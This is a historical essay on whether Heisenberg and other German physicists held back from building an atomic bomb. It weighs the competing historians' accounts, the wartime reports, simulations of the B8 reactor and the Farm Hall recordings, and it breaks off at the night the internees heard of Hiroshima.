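# Did German scientists hold back from building an atomic bomb? Heisenberg, Farm Hall and Copenhagen

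## The German uranium project and the rival explanations of its failure

The German uranium project, which its members nicknamed the Uranium Club (Uranverein), was a programme of military research into nuclear fission that ran from 1939 to 1945. It was a loose network of university and institute groups. Kant (2002), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, counts not many more than seventy to a hundred scientists in all. The project ended the war with neither a bomb nor a working reactor. Fear of a German bomb had helped drive the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic weapons, so the discovery that Germany had never made a big effort to build one needed explaining. Historians and physicists have offered explanations ever since, and they disagree mostly about the physicist Werner Heisenberg.

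### The physics and the dates

Fission is the splitting of an atomic nucleus. When a neutron, an uncharged particle, splits a uranium nucleus, it releases a few more neutrons and about 100 million times as much energy per atom as a chemical reaction. If, on average, one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the chain reaction sustains itself. Physicists call the average number that do so the multiplication factor, k, and the point where k reaches 1 is called criticality.

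Natural uranium cannot sustain a chain reaction on its own. Only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, which neutrons of any speed can split. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. Heisenberg explained this to German research officials in February 1942 by comparing neutrons to a population, in a talk that the historian David Cassidy later introduced in English as *A Lecture on Bomb Physics*. He likened fissions to marriages that produce children and captures to deaths, with deaths outnumbering births in natural uranium.

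One remedy is to concentrate the uranium-235. A nearly pure lump will explode if it is big enough that more neutrons are produced inside it than escape through its surface. The smallest such lump is called the critical mass. But the two forms of uranium are chemically identical and differ in weight by little more than 1%, so separating them takes enormous plants. The other remedy is to use natural uranium and surround it with a substance that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily. Very pure graphite works, as does heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. The Germans chose heavy water. The result is a reactor, which the Germans called a uranium machine, and it releases energy steadily.

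A reactor can produce material for a bomb. Some of its uranium-238 captures neutrons and turns, in steps, into plutonium, a new element that can explode as uranium-235 does and that can be separated chemically. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg's younger colleague and close friend, pointed the army towards this route in July 1940. A scientist's statement that he worked only on a reactor therefore leaves open whether he wanted a bomb. A running reactor was still a long way from a weapon, though. Rudolf Peierls, a former student of Heisenberg's who worked on the British and American bomb, described the remaining work in The New York Review of Books in 1993. It would have required large reactors with cooling, chemistry on highly radioactive fuel, and a way to detonate plutonium. He called detonation the hardest problem solved at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory.

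Heisenberg (1901–1976) had founded quantum mechanics in his twenties and won the Nobel Prize for 1932. He never joined the Nazi party. In 1937 the SS newspaper attacked him as a "white Jew" for his support of modern physics, and he appealed to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who eventually cleared him. Landsman (2002), in *Getting even with Heisenberg*, also describes his wartime tours of occupied countries as a sort of cultural ambassador for Germany. American friends had urged him to emigrate in the summer of 1939, but he returned to Germany.

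Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938, and in September 1939 Army Ordnance, the German army's weapons office, called up Heisenberg and others to study its uses. In September 1941 Heisenberg travelled to occupied Copenhagen and talked with his old mentor Niels Bohr about atomic weapons. The army declined to take the research to an industrial scale and in 1942 handed it to civilian bodies. The last reactor experiment, in 1945, fell short of criticality. That year the British interned ten of the scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, where hidden microphones recorded their reactions to the bombing of Hiroshima. The British government released the transcripts in 1992.

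### Heisenberg, Goudsmit and Jungk

Heisenberg published his own account in *Nature*, as *Research in Germany on the Technical Application of Atomic Energy* (1947). He argued that the project could not have succeeded under war conditions. The experts did not press the high command for a great industrial effort, he wrote, because to win support they would have had to promise early results they knew they could not deliver. He went further, claiming that he and his colleagues had "consciously striven to keep control of the project" and had steered it towards a reactor. In the end, he wrote, they "were spared the decision" whether to aim at atomic bombs. Amand Lucas, a physicist writing in *Europhysics News* (2007), noticed that earlier in the article Heisenberg wrote of atomic weapons when he meant the Allies and of atomic energy when he meant the Germans.

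The closing sentences are hard to reconcile. If the physicists steered the work away from bombs, they had made the decision that events are said to have spared them.

Samuel Goudsmit rejected both halves of this account. He was a Dutch-born American physicist, a friend of Heisenberg's before the war, and the scientific head of Alsos, the intelligence mission that had tracked down the German nuclear scientists. His parents had died at Auschwitz. In his book *Alsos* (1947), he argued that the Germans had tried to build a bomb and failed because of their own blunders and Nazi rule. He blamed meddling officials, complacency, the expulsion of Jewish scientists, and a hero worship of Heisenberg that left his mistakes unquestioned. He also claimed that the Germans had thought a bomb was a reactor running out of control and had overlooked plutonium.

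Heisenberg protested by letter, and he had the better case on the physics. Goudsmit conceded the point about plutonium in 1948 but then claimed that the Germans had not understood the role of fast neutrons in a bomb, which Walker, in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, says was also wrong. A mutual friend, the mathematician Bartel van der Waerden, asked Heisenberg whether his wartime talk of nuclear explosives had been a ruse to get money for physics. Heisenberg replied in April 1948 that he would have considered it a crime to make atomic bombs for Hitler, which leaves open what he actually did. *Alsos* still persuaded people. In *War on Heisenberg*, the chemist Max Perutz recalled Heisenberg telling him in 1947 that he had never wanted to build Hitler a bomb. Perutz believed him until he read Goudsmit.

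Robert Jungk made the conscience story famous with *Brighter than a Thousand Suns*, published in German in 1956, which presented the German physicists as having conspired to deny Hitler the bomb. *Two Letters from Werner Heisenberg to Robert Jungk* preserves Heisenberg's response. He praised the book but did not want Jungk to think he had belonged to a resistance movement. He wrote that he felt ashamed before the men who tried to overthrow Hitler on 20 July 1944, some of whom were his friends. In January 1957 he wrote that the physicists knew by late 1941 that bombs were possible but enormously difficult to build, and that this gave them "a decisive amount of influence". By his account, they could truthfully tell officials either that bombs would probably come too late for the war or that an all-out effort might yet produce them in time.

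This claim is subtler than Jungk's because it requires no plot or lie, only a choice of which truth to stress. As Peierls remarked, Heisenberg never publicly disowned Jungk's version, though according to Landsman, Jungk himself eventually did.

### Powers, Rose and Walker

The journalist Thomas Powers revived the argument in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), and went beyond anything Heisenberg had written. He concluded that Heisenberg "killed" the project rather than merely standing aside and letting it die. Powers thought that official records could not reveal intentions, so he searched letters, diaries, recollections and intelligence files for what he called "the shadow history of the war". Kevles (1993) sets out Powers's case in *Heisenberg's Uncertainties*. In this account, Heisenberg stressed the difficulties whenever he mentioned the explosive, and kept to himself how little uranium-235 a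 bomb would take. In June 1942 he also asked Albert Speer, the armaments minister, for so little money that Speer gave the work a low priority. Powers explained why this matters to him in The New York Review of Books in October 2000. He wrote that if no scientist has ever found an effective way to refuse, those who built bombs have nothing to explain, but he believed that Heisenberg "did find a way to say no".

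The historian Paul Lawrence Rose took the opposite view in *Heisenberg and the Nazi Atomic Bomb Project* (1998). He wrote that if Heisenberg had been able to produce a bomb, "he certainly would have done so". Rose argued that in 1940 Heisenberg miscalculated the amount of uranium-235 needed, getting a figure so high that a bomb seemed out of reach, and that he then overestimated the time and scale that plutonium would require. In Rose's view, these errors made the bomb a low priority, so it was "ridiculous to bring in considerations of morality here". He tied this argument to a broader thesis that the German mentality was radically different from what he called the Western one.

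Powers and Rose disagree, but both assume that Heisenberg's thinking determined whether Germany would get a bomb. Mark Walker, whose history of the project appeared in 1989, thinks that this assumption misled Heisenberg and Goudsmit too. Army Ordnance made the decision. Its officials knew what reactors and separated uranium were for, and they declined to expand the work because of the military situation, competing demands and scarce materials. Walker still calls the project a nuclear weapons programme and maintains that its scientists understood its purpose. He allows that some of them, Heisenberg included, may not have wanted German bombs, but he finds no documents to support a claim of wilful obstruction, and asks why they should have tried to prevent what they knew could not happen before the war ended. This argument is stronger for 1942 and after than for the first two years, when nobody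 yet knew whether Germany could build a bomb in time.

Walker also compared the printed version of Heisenberg's postwar article with a surviving draft. In the draft, Heisenberg stated that a reactor could produce material for nuclear explosives. In print, he called this only "more probable" and added that nobody had discussed carrying it out. He also moved the decision against expansion from Army Ordnance to the later meeting with Speer, in which he had played a large part.

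In his later book *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), Walker argues that the legend was created at Farm Hall and that the project mattered chiefly because of how the Allies perceived it. Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, accepts most of this but objects to Walker's suggestion that nobody in Britain or America had a comprehensive grasp of bomb physics in mid-1942 either. He points out that British and American reports of 1940 and 1941 had already dealt with critical mass, yield, triggering and premature detonation.

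### Disputes over method

Peierls criticised Powers for relying on secondary writers such as Jungk and David Irving, and for tending to treat any work on fission as work on a bomb. Powers described Frédéric Joliot-Curie's 1939 finding that fission releases further neutrons as another way of saying "bomb", though a chain reaction also drives a reactor. More seriously, he quoted a phrase from a letter to suggest that Goudsmit was still furious after thirty years. Peierls, who had received the letter, printed more of it. Goudsmit had written that he had "had time to think", and had wondered whether any of his prominent colleagues had shown the humane leadership he once expected of Heisenberg.

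Landsman goes too far in writing that all scholarly critics received Powers's book negatively. Kevles, a historian of science, thought that Powers credited Heisenberg with too much knowledge of bomb physics, but he accepted that moral reluctance had contributed to the project's failure.

In February 2001, Powers replied in The New York Review of Books to another critic, the physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who had faulted his physics. Powers conceded that he was no physicist but said his critics kept missing an anomaly: the German army took up fission two years before the American government took a serious interest, then dropped it and left no substantial record of its reasons. Peierls had already disputed the two-year lead, pointing out that laboratory studies in Britain and America began in early 1940, which cuts it to six months at most. Powers is partly right about the missing record. The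 army's long technical evaluation survives, but it recommended going ahead, so it cannot by itself show why those higher up refused. Powers attributes the refusal to Heisenberg's influence, while Walker attributes it to the state of the war.

In May 2002, again in The New York Review of Books, Powers also complained that historians in general diligently document complicity with the Nazis but treat claims of resistance with "extreme skepticism". Some of that scepticism is reasonable when those who claim resistance stand to gain from the claim.

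Reviewers criticised Rose too. *Still uncertain about Heisenberg*, a 1999 review in Physics World, accused him of setting out to make Heisenberg both a devil and a fool, of "Germanophobia", and of ignoring or reinterpreting whatever contradicted his thesis. For instance, Rose used Cassidy's biography of Heisenberg as a main source, although Cassidy judged Heisenberg quite differently.

A more specific charge came from Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present to the German Military*. They went back to a document on which Rose had relied, Heisenberg's report to Army Ordnance of December 1939. In it Heisenberg considered a uranium sphere of radius R, with a neutron source and a surrounding jacket to reflect neutrons. He compared n′, the number of neutrons escaping each second, with n, the number the source supplies each second, and found

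n′/n = 1 / cos(R/l)

where l, the diffusion length, measures how far neutrons spread through the material. The ratio climbs as the sphere grows and becomes infinite at R = (π/2)l. That is the critical radius, at which the chain reaction no longer needs the source. Rose took n to mean neutrons that fission produces inside the sphere, read the formula as a simple balance between those and the escaping ones, and traced Heisenberg's later miscalculation back to it. If Meyer and Schwarz are right, that link breaks. Their own case for Heisenberg's competence is more speculative. They concede that the report contains no derivation for a bomb, only scattered pieces from which he should have been able to make one.

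Rose defended himself in the May 2002 exchange by citing reports of 1940 in which Heisenberg's team had analysed an exploding reactor, the army evaluation of 1942 and the Farm Hall transcripts. He accused Powers of a "flat-earther mentality of denial" and of applying to uranium-235 an army estimate that concerned only plutonium. But his reviewers had objected to how he read documents, and listing them does not answer that objection.

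### Four claims that need separating

In 2000, a reviewer for the American Physical Society divided the controversy into a technical question, how well Heisenberg understood a nuclear explosion, and a moral one, how he felt about building a bomb for Hitler. This division leaves out whether his understanding or his feelings affected the outcome, since a physicist can understand a bomb and dread it without influencing whether his country builds one. The writers above make four claims between them, often two or three at once.

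Sabotage means that someone who could have advanced the project deliberately made it fail, by falsifying a figure, hiding a result or leading colleagues into a dead end. Powers claims that Heisenberg did this, which requires that Heisenberg knew more than he told. If so, we would expect to find a correct calculation from before August 1945, a difference between what he told friends and what he told officials, and some private sign, once the danger had passed, that he had been keeping a secret. Reports in which he freely described routes to a bomb would be strong evidence against the claim.

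A physicist who quietly withheld effort would not have had to lie. He could have answered officials' questions, volunteered nothing and requested modest sums. Heisenberg's 1957 letter comes close to claiming that he did this. The signs of such conduct would be missed opportunities, such as not pressing a minister for more support or leaving a calculation unfinished while colleagues pushed ahead. But a theorist who was bored by engineering, or who thought the bomb could not arrive in time, might have missed the same opportunities. Distinguishing these explanations requires evidence of motive from before Hiroshima, when nobody yet had a reputation to repair.

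Peierls found it convincing that the German scientists were relieved not to be asked to build a bomb. Their relief does not explain why Germany had no bomb, because others made that decision. The physicist Klaus Gottstein gives a sympathetic version, in which the outcome of 1942 spared Heisenberg a choice between joining a large bomb project and risking his life by refusing. If this account is right, the evidence should show that officials decided on military and economic grounds and that the scientists sincerely believed a bomb was years away. The scientists might also say they were glad while resenting that they had lost the race. Peierls called it anybody's guess what they would have done if asked.

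Germany may have been unable to build a bomb because its scientists lacked understanding or because the country lacked the means. If the scientists lacked understanding, as Rose argues, their reports should contain errors that nobody corrected, and the news of Hiroshima should have baffled them. If Germany lacked the means, the records should show scarce materials, bombed plants and costs that no wartime ministry would accept, whatever the physicists knew. In both cases, we would expect to find that people tried, by requesting uranium, heavy water and money and by running experiments that they wanted to work.

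Several of these explanations can be true together. Scientists who were unable to build a bomb could easily have been relieved about it, and a physicist could sincerely withhold effort from a project that was going to fail anyway. Sabotage and ignorance are harder to combine, because Heisenberg could not have hidden a figure he had never worked out.

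## Wartime records and surviving uranium: what the project attempted and could have achieved

### What Heisenberg told the authorities

Heisenberg told Army Ordnance about a uranium explosive before the end of 1939. His report that December, like its sequel in February 1940, dealt mainly with reactors. In the December report he also wrote that enriching uranium was the only way to make explosives stronger than existing ones "by several powers of ten", and that only almost pure uranium-235 would explode. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, point out that he was right about the purity needed, but for the wrong reason. He thought that even a little uranium-238 would capture the neutrons as they slowed down, which happens in a reactor but not in a bomb, where the neutrons stay fast.

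Heisenberg devoted half a page out of forty-two to the explosive. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, call the passage a vague description of an exploding reactor. McCauley (2024) rates the mathematics more highly, because Heisenberg's critical-radius formula also holds for a bomb. Either way, the army knew from the first winter of the war that a bomb was conceivable and what material it would need.

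Heisenberg also said that a bomb would take too long. *Serpent 2 simulations of the historic Haigerloch B8 nuclear reactor of 1945* (Wiesenmüller, Huaccho Zavala and colleagues, 2025) reports that when he was asked about nuclear weapons at a conference in October 1939, he said that physics allowed them but that technical and economic problems ruled them out for the next few years. General Emil Leeb, who ran Army Ordnance from April 1940, wrote after the war that his office had not expected a bomb in time either.

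The army decided to give up the project in December 1941, when German forces were stalled outside Moscow. On 5 December, Erich Schumann, the head of research at Army Ordnance, wrote to the institute directors that the work could be justified only if an application was certain in the foreseeable future. According to Reed's *Piles of piles* (2020), a conference on 16 December decided to cut the army's funding and return control to the Reich Research Council, a civilian body. Popp and de Klerk put the army's time limit at nine months. Even without any exaggeration of its difficulties, a bomb would have failed that test.

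Ten weeks later, on 26 February 1942, Heisenberg gave a lecture sponsored by the Education Ministry, which was taking over the research. In the translation in Heisenberg and Cassidy, he described both routes to a bomb. He said that pure uranium-235 would be an explosive "of unimaginable force", though very hard to obtain. A running reactor would produce element 94, later named plutonium, which he said was very probably just as powerful and much easier to extract. He remarked that the Americans seemed to be working hard on enrichment. He also suggested using reactors to power ships, and submarines that would need no oxygen, and stressed that the work could not have advanced without generous support. He gave no date or cost for a bomb and did not say how much uranium-235 it would need.

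Heisenberg's promotion of plutonium to a ministry is hard to reconcile with Powers's claim that he talked officials out of a bomb, because he had no reason to promote it if he wanted to discourage their interest. Powers could answer that Heisenberg was protecting his reactor's budget and that the missing figures were the important ones, but the Farm Hall recordings cast doubt on whether Heisenberg had reliable figures.

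In early June 1942, Speer met the scientists and several military leaders, some of whom had become interested in a bomb. (Cassidy dates the meeting to 4 June and Reed to 6 June.) Heisenberg advised that Germany could not produce a bomb because it had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale. Speer approved some building work, including a bunker in Berlin for a large reactor. Field Marshal Erhard Milch, who was in charge of aircraft production, later remembered the scientists' presentation as unconvincing.

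Speer's memoirs provide some of the best evidence for Powers's argument. Speer recalled that he offered to have cyclotrons built as large as the American ones or larger, and that Heisenberg declined for lack of experience. Without a working reactor, a cyclotron, which is a particle accelerator, was the only means of making enough plutonium to study. Popp and de Klerk call Heisenberg's answer nonsensical because Walther Bothe was already building a cyclotron in Heidelberg and his colleague Wolfgang Gentner had worked with one at Berkeley. But Bothe's machine took six years and started up only in the autumn of 1944, so a cyclotron ordered in June 1942 would probably have come too late to matter.

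On 1 October 1941 Heisenberg wrote to his friend Hermann Heimpel that it was *Phantasterei*, imagination run wild, to think of using atomic energy for large-scale destruction, though he did not exclude it for the distant future. The letter gives no sign that he was secretly holding back. Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, cites it in arguing that Heisenberg neither sabotaged the project nor bungled it, and that the authorities accepted a sound judgement. The letter matches what Heisenberg told the army, but he was writing about secret work in wartime and had to consider who else might read it.

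The records support a weaker claim than the one Powers made. Heisenberg's caution may have made it easier for officials to decide against a bomb project, but the army had its own reasons for doing so and knew about both routes to a bomb.

Research continued because it was cheap and because a reactor still appealed, above all to the navy, which wanted one to power ships. The programme cost about 10 million marks between 1939 and 1945, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket. The uranium project never had high standing. In 1941, while the army still ran it, the armed forces drafted ten of the younger staff at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin, including almost all the doctoral students working on uranium.

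### A project without a bomb programme

The opening pages of the army's long evaluation of February 1942 praised element 94 (plutonium) as an explosive. Popp and de Klerk went through the technical chapters, which drew on 135 secret reports, and found no work on plutonium and no bomb physics beyond Heisenberg's early ideas about an exploding reactor. The plan was to get a reactor running first, then develop it for practical and military use, and later produce an explosive, though nobody could yet judge the prospects for that last stage.

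The project's staff were spread over 22 institutes in 12 cities, and none of them was a graduate engineer. The Leipzig group consisted of the physicist Robert Döpel, his wife (a lawyer) and one technician. In 1942 it became the first in Germany to measure more neutrons coming out of a reactor experiment than went in. Heisenberg, who designed the group's experiments, spent much of his time on other work, publishing three long papers on elementary particles during the war and editing a book on cosmic rays.

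Walker holds that the scientists worked as hard as they could with the materials they had. Popp and de Klerk disagree. They list twelve "peculiarities" of the project, all of which they say caused delay, and conclude that "there must have been a strategy". They believe the scientists, and even Army Ordnance, passed up a possible success to avoid arousing political interest in a bomb.

One of their better examples is an experiment that the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck planned in the spring of 1940. Harteck had borrowed 15 tonnes of dry ice to slow the neutrons and wanted all the uranium oxide he could get. Kurt Diebner, the army physicist who managed the project, and Heisenberg let him have 185 kilograms, and the experiment failed. A recent calculation suggests that 12 to 20 tonnes of oxide would have produced a self-sustaining reaction. Heisenberg admitted long afterwards that he had opposed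 the "big experiment". Still, German refiners produced only about 30 tonnes of purified oxide during the war, so Diebner may not have had 12 tonnes to give. Karl Wirtz, who built reactors with Heisenberg, suspected that Diebner wanted such experiments for himself.

Popp and de Klerk's argument from twelve coincidences has lost some of its force since 2023. They then called the army's choice of heavy water over graphite scientifically dubious, but now, writing with Reed, they call it correct. They also maintained that the German reactors had no control rods, so the scientists cannot have meant them to go critical. But Wiesenmüller and colleagues note that Heisenberg's design for the last reactor included cadmium rods to absorb neutrons. The reactor team also poured in the heavy water gradually while watching the neutron count, which is a sensible way to approach criticality. More generally,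 a project without powerful backers would also have run late in every department. Popp and de Klerk concede that they cannot prove their interpretation, because no internal papers of Army Ordnance survive.

### The two routes to a bomb

Popp, de Klerk and Reed ask what Germany could have done if it had tried to build a bomb. They start from what the Manhattan Project spent and built rather than inventing a German programme. They take the V-2 programme, which used some 60,000 concentration camp inmates and forced labourers, as their guide to the largest workforce Germany could have assembled.

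They judge that a uranium bomb was out of Germany's reach. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost about $1.2 billion of the Manhattan Project's $2 billion, and by the end of the war they used close to 1% of all American electricity. The United States generated about three times as much electricity as Germany. Even with these resources, the Americans had only enough enriched uranium for one bomb by mid-August 1945. The Germans had barely begun enrichment. Harteck spent two years on a method that separates gases by heat, but it hardly worked with uranium hexafluoride, the one practical uranium gas. He turned to centrifuges in late 1941, copying an American type developed by Jesse Beams. Beams examined the German results after the war and found that by its end the Germans were still far behind where the Americans had been in 1943. Heisenberg's advice to Speer about enrichment was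 therefore right.

Plutonium was a less hopeless route. The American plant at Hanford, Washington, cost about $390 million, roughly half as much as the V-2 program. A reactor running on natural uranium makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power. Hanford's three 250-megawatt reactors made about 560 grams a day, enough for a Nagasaki-type bomb every eleven days. A single 100-megawatt German reactor would have taken about 80 days to make enough for one bomb. Extracting the plutonium would have taken more time, and would probably have been done in caverns to protect the work from bombing.

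Germany was far from building such a reactor. It produced about 13.7 tonnes of uranium metal during the war, while the American pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, which reached only 4 megawatts, held 100 tonnes. The army did have experts in shaped explosive charges who could have helped with detonation. Popp and colleagues conclude that a few plutonium bombs might have been ready in 1944 if an aggressive, coordinated programme had begun by about mid-1940, but that even then the odds were very low.

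In mid-1940 Germany had just defeated France and seemed to need no new weapon. It also lacked anything like the memorandum that Otto Frisch and Peierls wrote in Birmingham that March, which explained in a few pages how uranium-235 and fast neutrons would make a bomb. Without such a document, officials had no basis for committing huge sums. Popp and colleagues therefore say that the bomb programme "was never started" and so did not fail.

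This estimate is more careful than the one Popp and de Klerk gave in 2023, when they put the first plutonium bombs at about 100 million marks. They spread the cost of the American plants over a capacity of 36 bombs a year, but Germany would have had to pay for a plant before it had any bombs.

### The B8 reactor

The last German reactor experiment, B8, took place in April 1945 in a rock cellar at Haigerloch, in south-western Germany. Heisenberg and Wirtz hung 664 cubes of natural uranium, each 5 centimetres across, on wires in a vessel holding about 1,400 litres of heavy water. They surrounded the vessel with 40 centimetres of graphite to reflect escaping neutrons, and then with ordinary water. They measured 6.7 times as many slow neutrons outside the core with the uranium and heavy water in place as without them. Heisenberg expected this ratio to grow without limit at criticality, like the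 ratio in his 1939 formula.

Heisenberg wrote in 1947 that "a relatively small amount of uranium" would probably have been enough for the German reactor to sustain a chain reaction. In 1948 he put the shortfall at "not quite half" of the core's volume.

Park, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment*, tested this claim using evidence from the reactor's materials. They measured the density of one surviving uranium cube and confirmed that another was unenriched. For the heavy water, they used a 1947 American analysis that found a captured sample was 96.8% pure. They compared wartime analyses of the graphite's ash to estimate how much boron, a strong neutron absorber, the graphite contained. Their simulation of the reactor gave a neutron ratio of 6.5, close to Heisenberg's 1945 measurement of 6.7, and a k of 0.943.

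A k of 0.943 looks like a near miss. The amounts of material tell a different story:

| Configuration | Uranium (kg) | Heavy water (kg) | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| B8 as built | 1,538 | 1,549 | 0.943 |
| All German stocks combined | 2,572 | 1,890 | 0.959 |
| Critical, best ratio of heavy water to uranium | 3,111 | 3,453 | 1 |
| Critical, least uranium | 2,994 | 3,772 | 1 |
| Critical, least heavy water | 4,113 | 3,281 | 1 |
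| Chicago Pile 3, a working American reactor of 1944 | 2,493 | 3,767 | 1 |

At the best ratio, B8 needed about 2.0 times the uranium and 2.2 times the heavy water it had. Those amounts were 1.2 times the uranium and 1.8 times the heavy water that Park and colleagues estimate Germany had in total.

The reason the gap is so large is that B8 was losing neutrons through its surface. In an endless reactor of the same design, k would have been 1.116. A standard approximation for a real one is

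k = 1.116 / (1 + L)

where L is the number of neutrons that leak out for each one absorbed inside. B8's k of 0.943 gives an L of about 0.184, and criticality requires L to fall to 0.116. Leakage falls with the square of a reactor's size, so every dimension has to grow by about 26%, and 1.26 cubed is 2.0. This rough estimate treats the reflector very crudely, but it arrives at the same doubling that Park and colleagues found by simulating 1,222 different combinations of uranium and heavy water.

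Wiesenmüller and colleagues had reached a similar result with different software, finding a k of 0.952. They also tried Heisenberg's own remedy, widening the core's radius from 60 to 80 centimetres. Adding a fifth ring of uranium chains raised k only to 0.979. A sixth ring, with twice the original uranium, brought it to 0.998. They were puzzled that Heisenberg's ratio of 6.7 seemed to imply a k of just 0.85. They had read the ratio as the total number of neutrons descended from each starting neutron, which is 1/(1 − k). Park and colleagues explain that Heisenberg had compared the neutrons outside a full core with those outside an empty one, and that no simple formula converts his ratio into k.

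McCauley (2025), in *Heisenberg's reactor equation and his last reactor project B8*, disagrees about how much was missing. He solved Heisenberg's 1939 equation for a cylinder, the shape of B8, and found that the reactor was very nearly the right size to reach criticality. It comes out slightly below criticality with a full treatment of the reflector, and slightly above with Heisenberg's simpler rule for how many neutrons the reflector sends back.

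The evidence here favors the simulations over McCauley's diffusion calculation. Diffusion theory treats neutrons as a smooth density that spreads through the core much as heat does, while the simulations follow individual neutrons from collision to collision through the actual arrangement of cubes, water and graphite. Diffusion theory is least accurate near edges and strong absorbers, and B8 was a small reactor full of absorbing lumps that lost about 16% of its neutrons. McCauley's result also switches between subcritical and supercritical when he changes his assumption about the edge. He fairly points out that Heisenberg's rule about the ratio growing without limit was derived for a sphere and, by his analysis, fails for a cylinder. That could invalidate Heisenberg's extrapolation, but the simulations calculate k directly and do not depend on the rule. The simulated requirements also resemble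 those of Chicago Pile 3, which ran successfully and used 2.4 times as much heavy water as B8.

### Shortages and choices

Heavy water was the worst shortage. The only large source was a plant at Vemork in Norway, which made 2,840 kilograms during the war. The French removed 185 kilograms in 1940, an explosion at Leipzig in 1942 destroyed 140, and Norwegian saboteurs sank 679 in 1944. That left at most 1,836 kilograms for the German project.

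Bothe correctly measured the neutron absorption of German graphite in 1941. Historians have often said that his measurement was wrong and misled the Germans, who should have used graphite as the Americans did. Reed still called it an experimental error in 2020. American manufacturers used petroleum coke, which Germany could not get after the British blockade cut off its supply in January 1940. The coke that German firms made from Ruhr coal contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons. The Germans knew that purity mattered. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) lists a report on producing extremely pure carbon that the physicist Georg Joos wrote for Army Ordnance in March 1940. The American team also ruled out graphite in early 1941, but found an unusually clean coke later that year.

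Park and colleagues calculate that no reactor made from the available German graphite and uranium could have gone critical, however large. Their figure for the boron in the late-war graphite is a weak point, because they inferred it from other impurities, since burning the graphite can drive boron off. Their calculations also suggest that purer uranium might have made the design work.

They conclude that Germany could not have built a reactor of either kind during the war. This is convincing for the materials that existed in 1945, but less so for what a determined government could have obtained from 1940 onwards. Harteck eventually improved the Norwegian process to yield 180 kilograms of heavy water a month. At that rate, the plant could have supplied a critical reactor in about nineteen months if nobody had bombed or sabotaged it. Germany also took 370 tonnes of uranium oxide from Belgium,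 but none of it reached the project. The shortages resulted partly from the low priority officials had given the work.

B8 also provides a rare check on Heisenberg's reliability as a witness. His measurements hold up well after eighty years, but he overstated how close he had come. The mistake may have been honest, since McCauley traces the proposed 20-centimetre enlargement to an inconsistent mixture of formulas for spheres and cylinders. Still, historians should be wary of Heisenberg's unsupported claims about what the project nearly achieved.

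By 1945, at least, Heisenberg wanted a reactor to work. When Allied forces closed in on Berlin and the equipment went to Diebner's laboratory in central Germany, he pressed Walther Gerlach, the project's last head, to send it on to Haigerloch. This counts against the theory that the scientists were avoiding a chain reaction, although a reactor in April 1945 could no longer have led to a bomb.

The absence of bomb work earlier in the war is harder to interpret, because moral reluctance and disbelief in the bomb would both have produced it. Popp and colleagues ask whether the Germans were keeping their distance from a brutal regime and answer, "We will never know." Fear of failure could also explain it. Abraham Esau, who ran the project for a time, warned colleagues that if they talked too much about a bomb, they might end up behind barbed wire for not delivering it. Heisenberg said in 1968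 that he had not wanted to get into "this bomb business", and added, "I wouldn't like to idealize this; we did it also for our personal safety."

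## The Farm Hall recordings: what the scientists said when they heard of Hiroshima

### How the British made the record

The British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall from July 1945 to January 1946. They were Heisenberg, Weizsäcker, Wirtz, Hahn, Harteck, Diebner, Gerlach, Erich Bagge, Horst Korsching and Max von Laue. Bagge and Korsching were younger men who had worked on separating uranium-235. Laue, a Nobel laureate and long-standing opponent of the Nazis, had done no fission research.

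British intelligence had hidden microphones in the bedrooms as well as the living rooms. As Bernstein and Cassidy explain in *Bomb Apologetics* (1995), the staff transcribed and translated only the conversations that seemed useful as intelligence. Major T. H. Rittner, the officer in charge, condensed these into a report every week or two. The first copy went to General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project.

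The recordings no longer exist. The staff resurfaced and reused the shellac discs, according to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022). They kept the German wording of only a few passages, including Heisenberg's 14 August lecture on the bomb. For nearly everything else, historians depend on a translator's choice of words and cannot hear whether a speaker was bitter or joking.

Goudsmit described the conversations in 1947 and Groves quoted from them in 1962, but the British government kept the full reports secret until early 1992. Bernstein reported in The New York Review of Books that August that the government released them after the presidents of the Royal Society and the British Academy, among others, signed a petition.

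The men may have suspected they were being overheard. On 6 July Diebner wondered aloud whether there were microphones. Heisenberg laughed and said the British were "not as cute as all that". His wife Elisabeth later wrote that some of the internees had searched behind the pictures and under the carpet, and that Heisenberg told her he had meant his remark as a joke on any eavesdroppers. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, also sees some signs that they knew someone was listening.

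But Gerlach probably did not expect microphones upstairs. In a conversation on 4 August that Wellerstein quotes, he told Heisenberg and Hahn that he had kept an informant's name from his interrogators, and he said the name aloud. Two days later, in his bedroom, he warned Hahn that nobody should admit in front of "these two Englishmen" that the Germans could have tried harder. The men still had reasons to impress one another, however.

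### The night of 6 August

Shortly before dinner on 6 August, Rittner told Hahn that the BBC had announced that an atomic bomb had been dropped. Hahn said he felt personally responsible for hundreds of thousands of deaths, because his discovery had made the bomb possible. Rittner calmed him with a good deal of alcohol, and Hahn told the others at dinner. *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, from German History in Documents and Images, contains the British translation of what followed.

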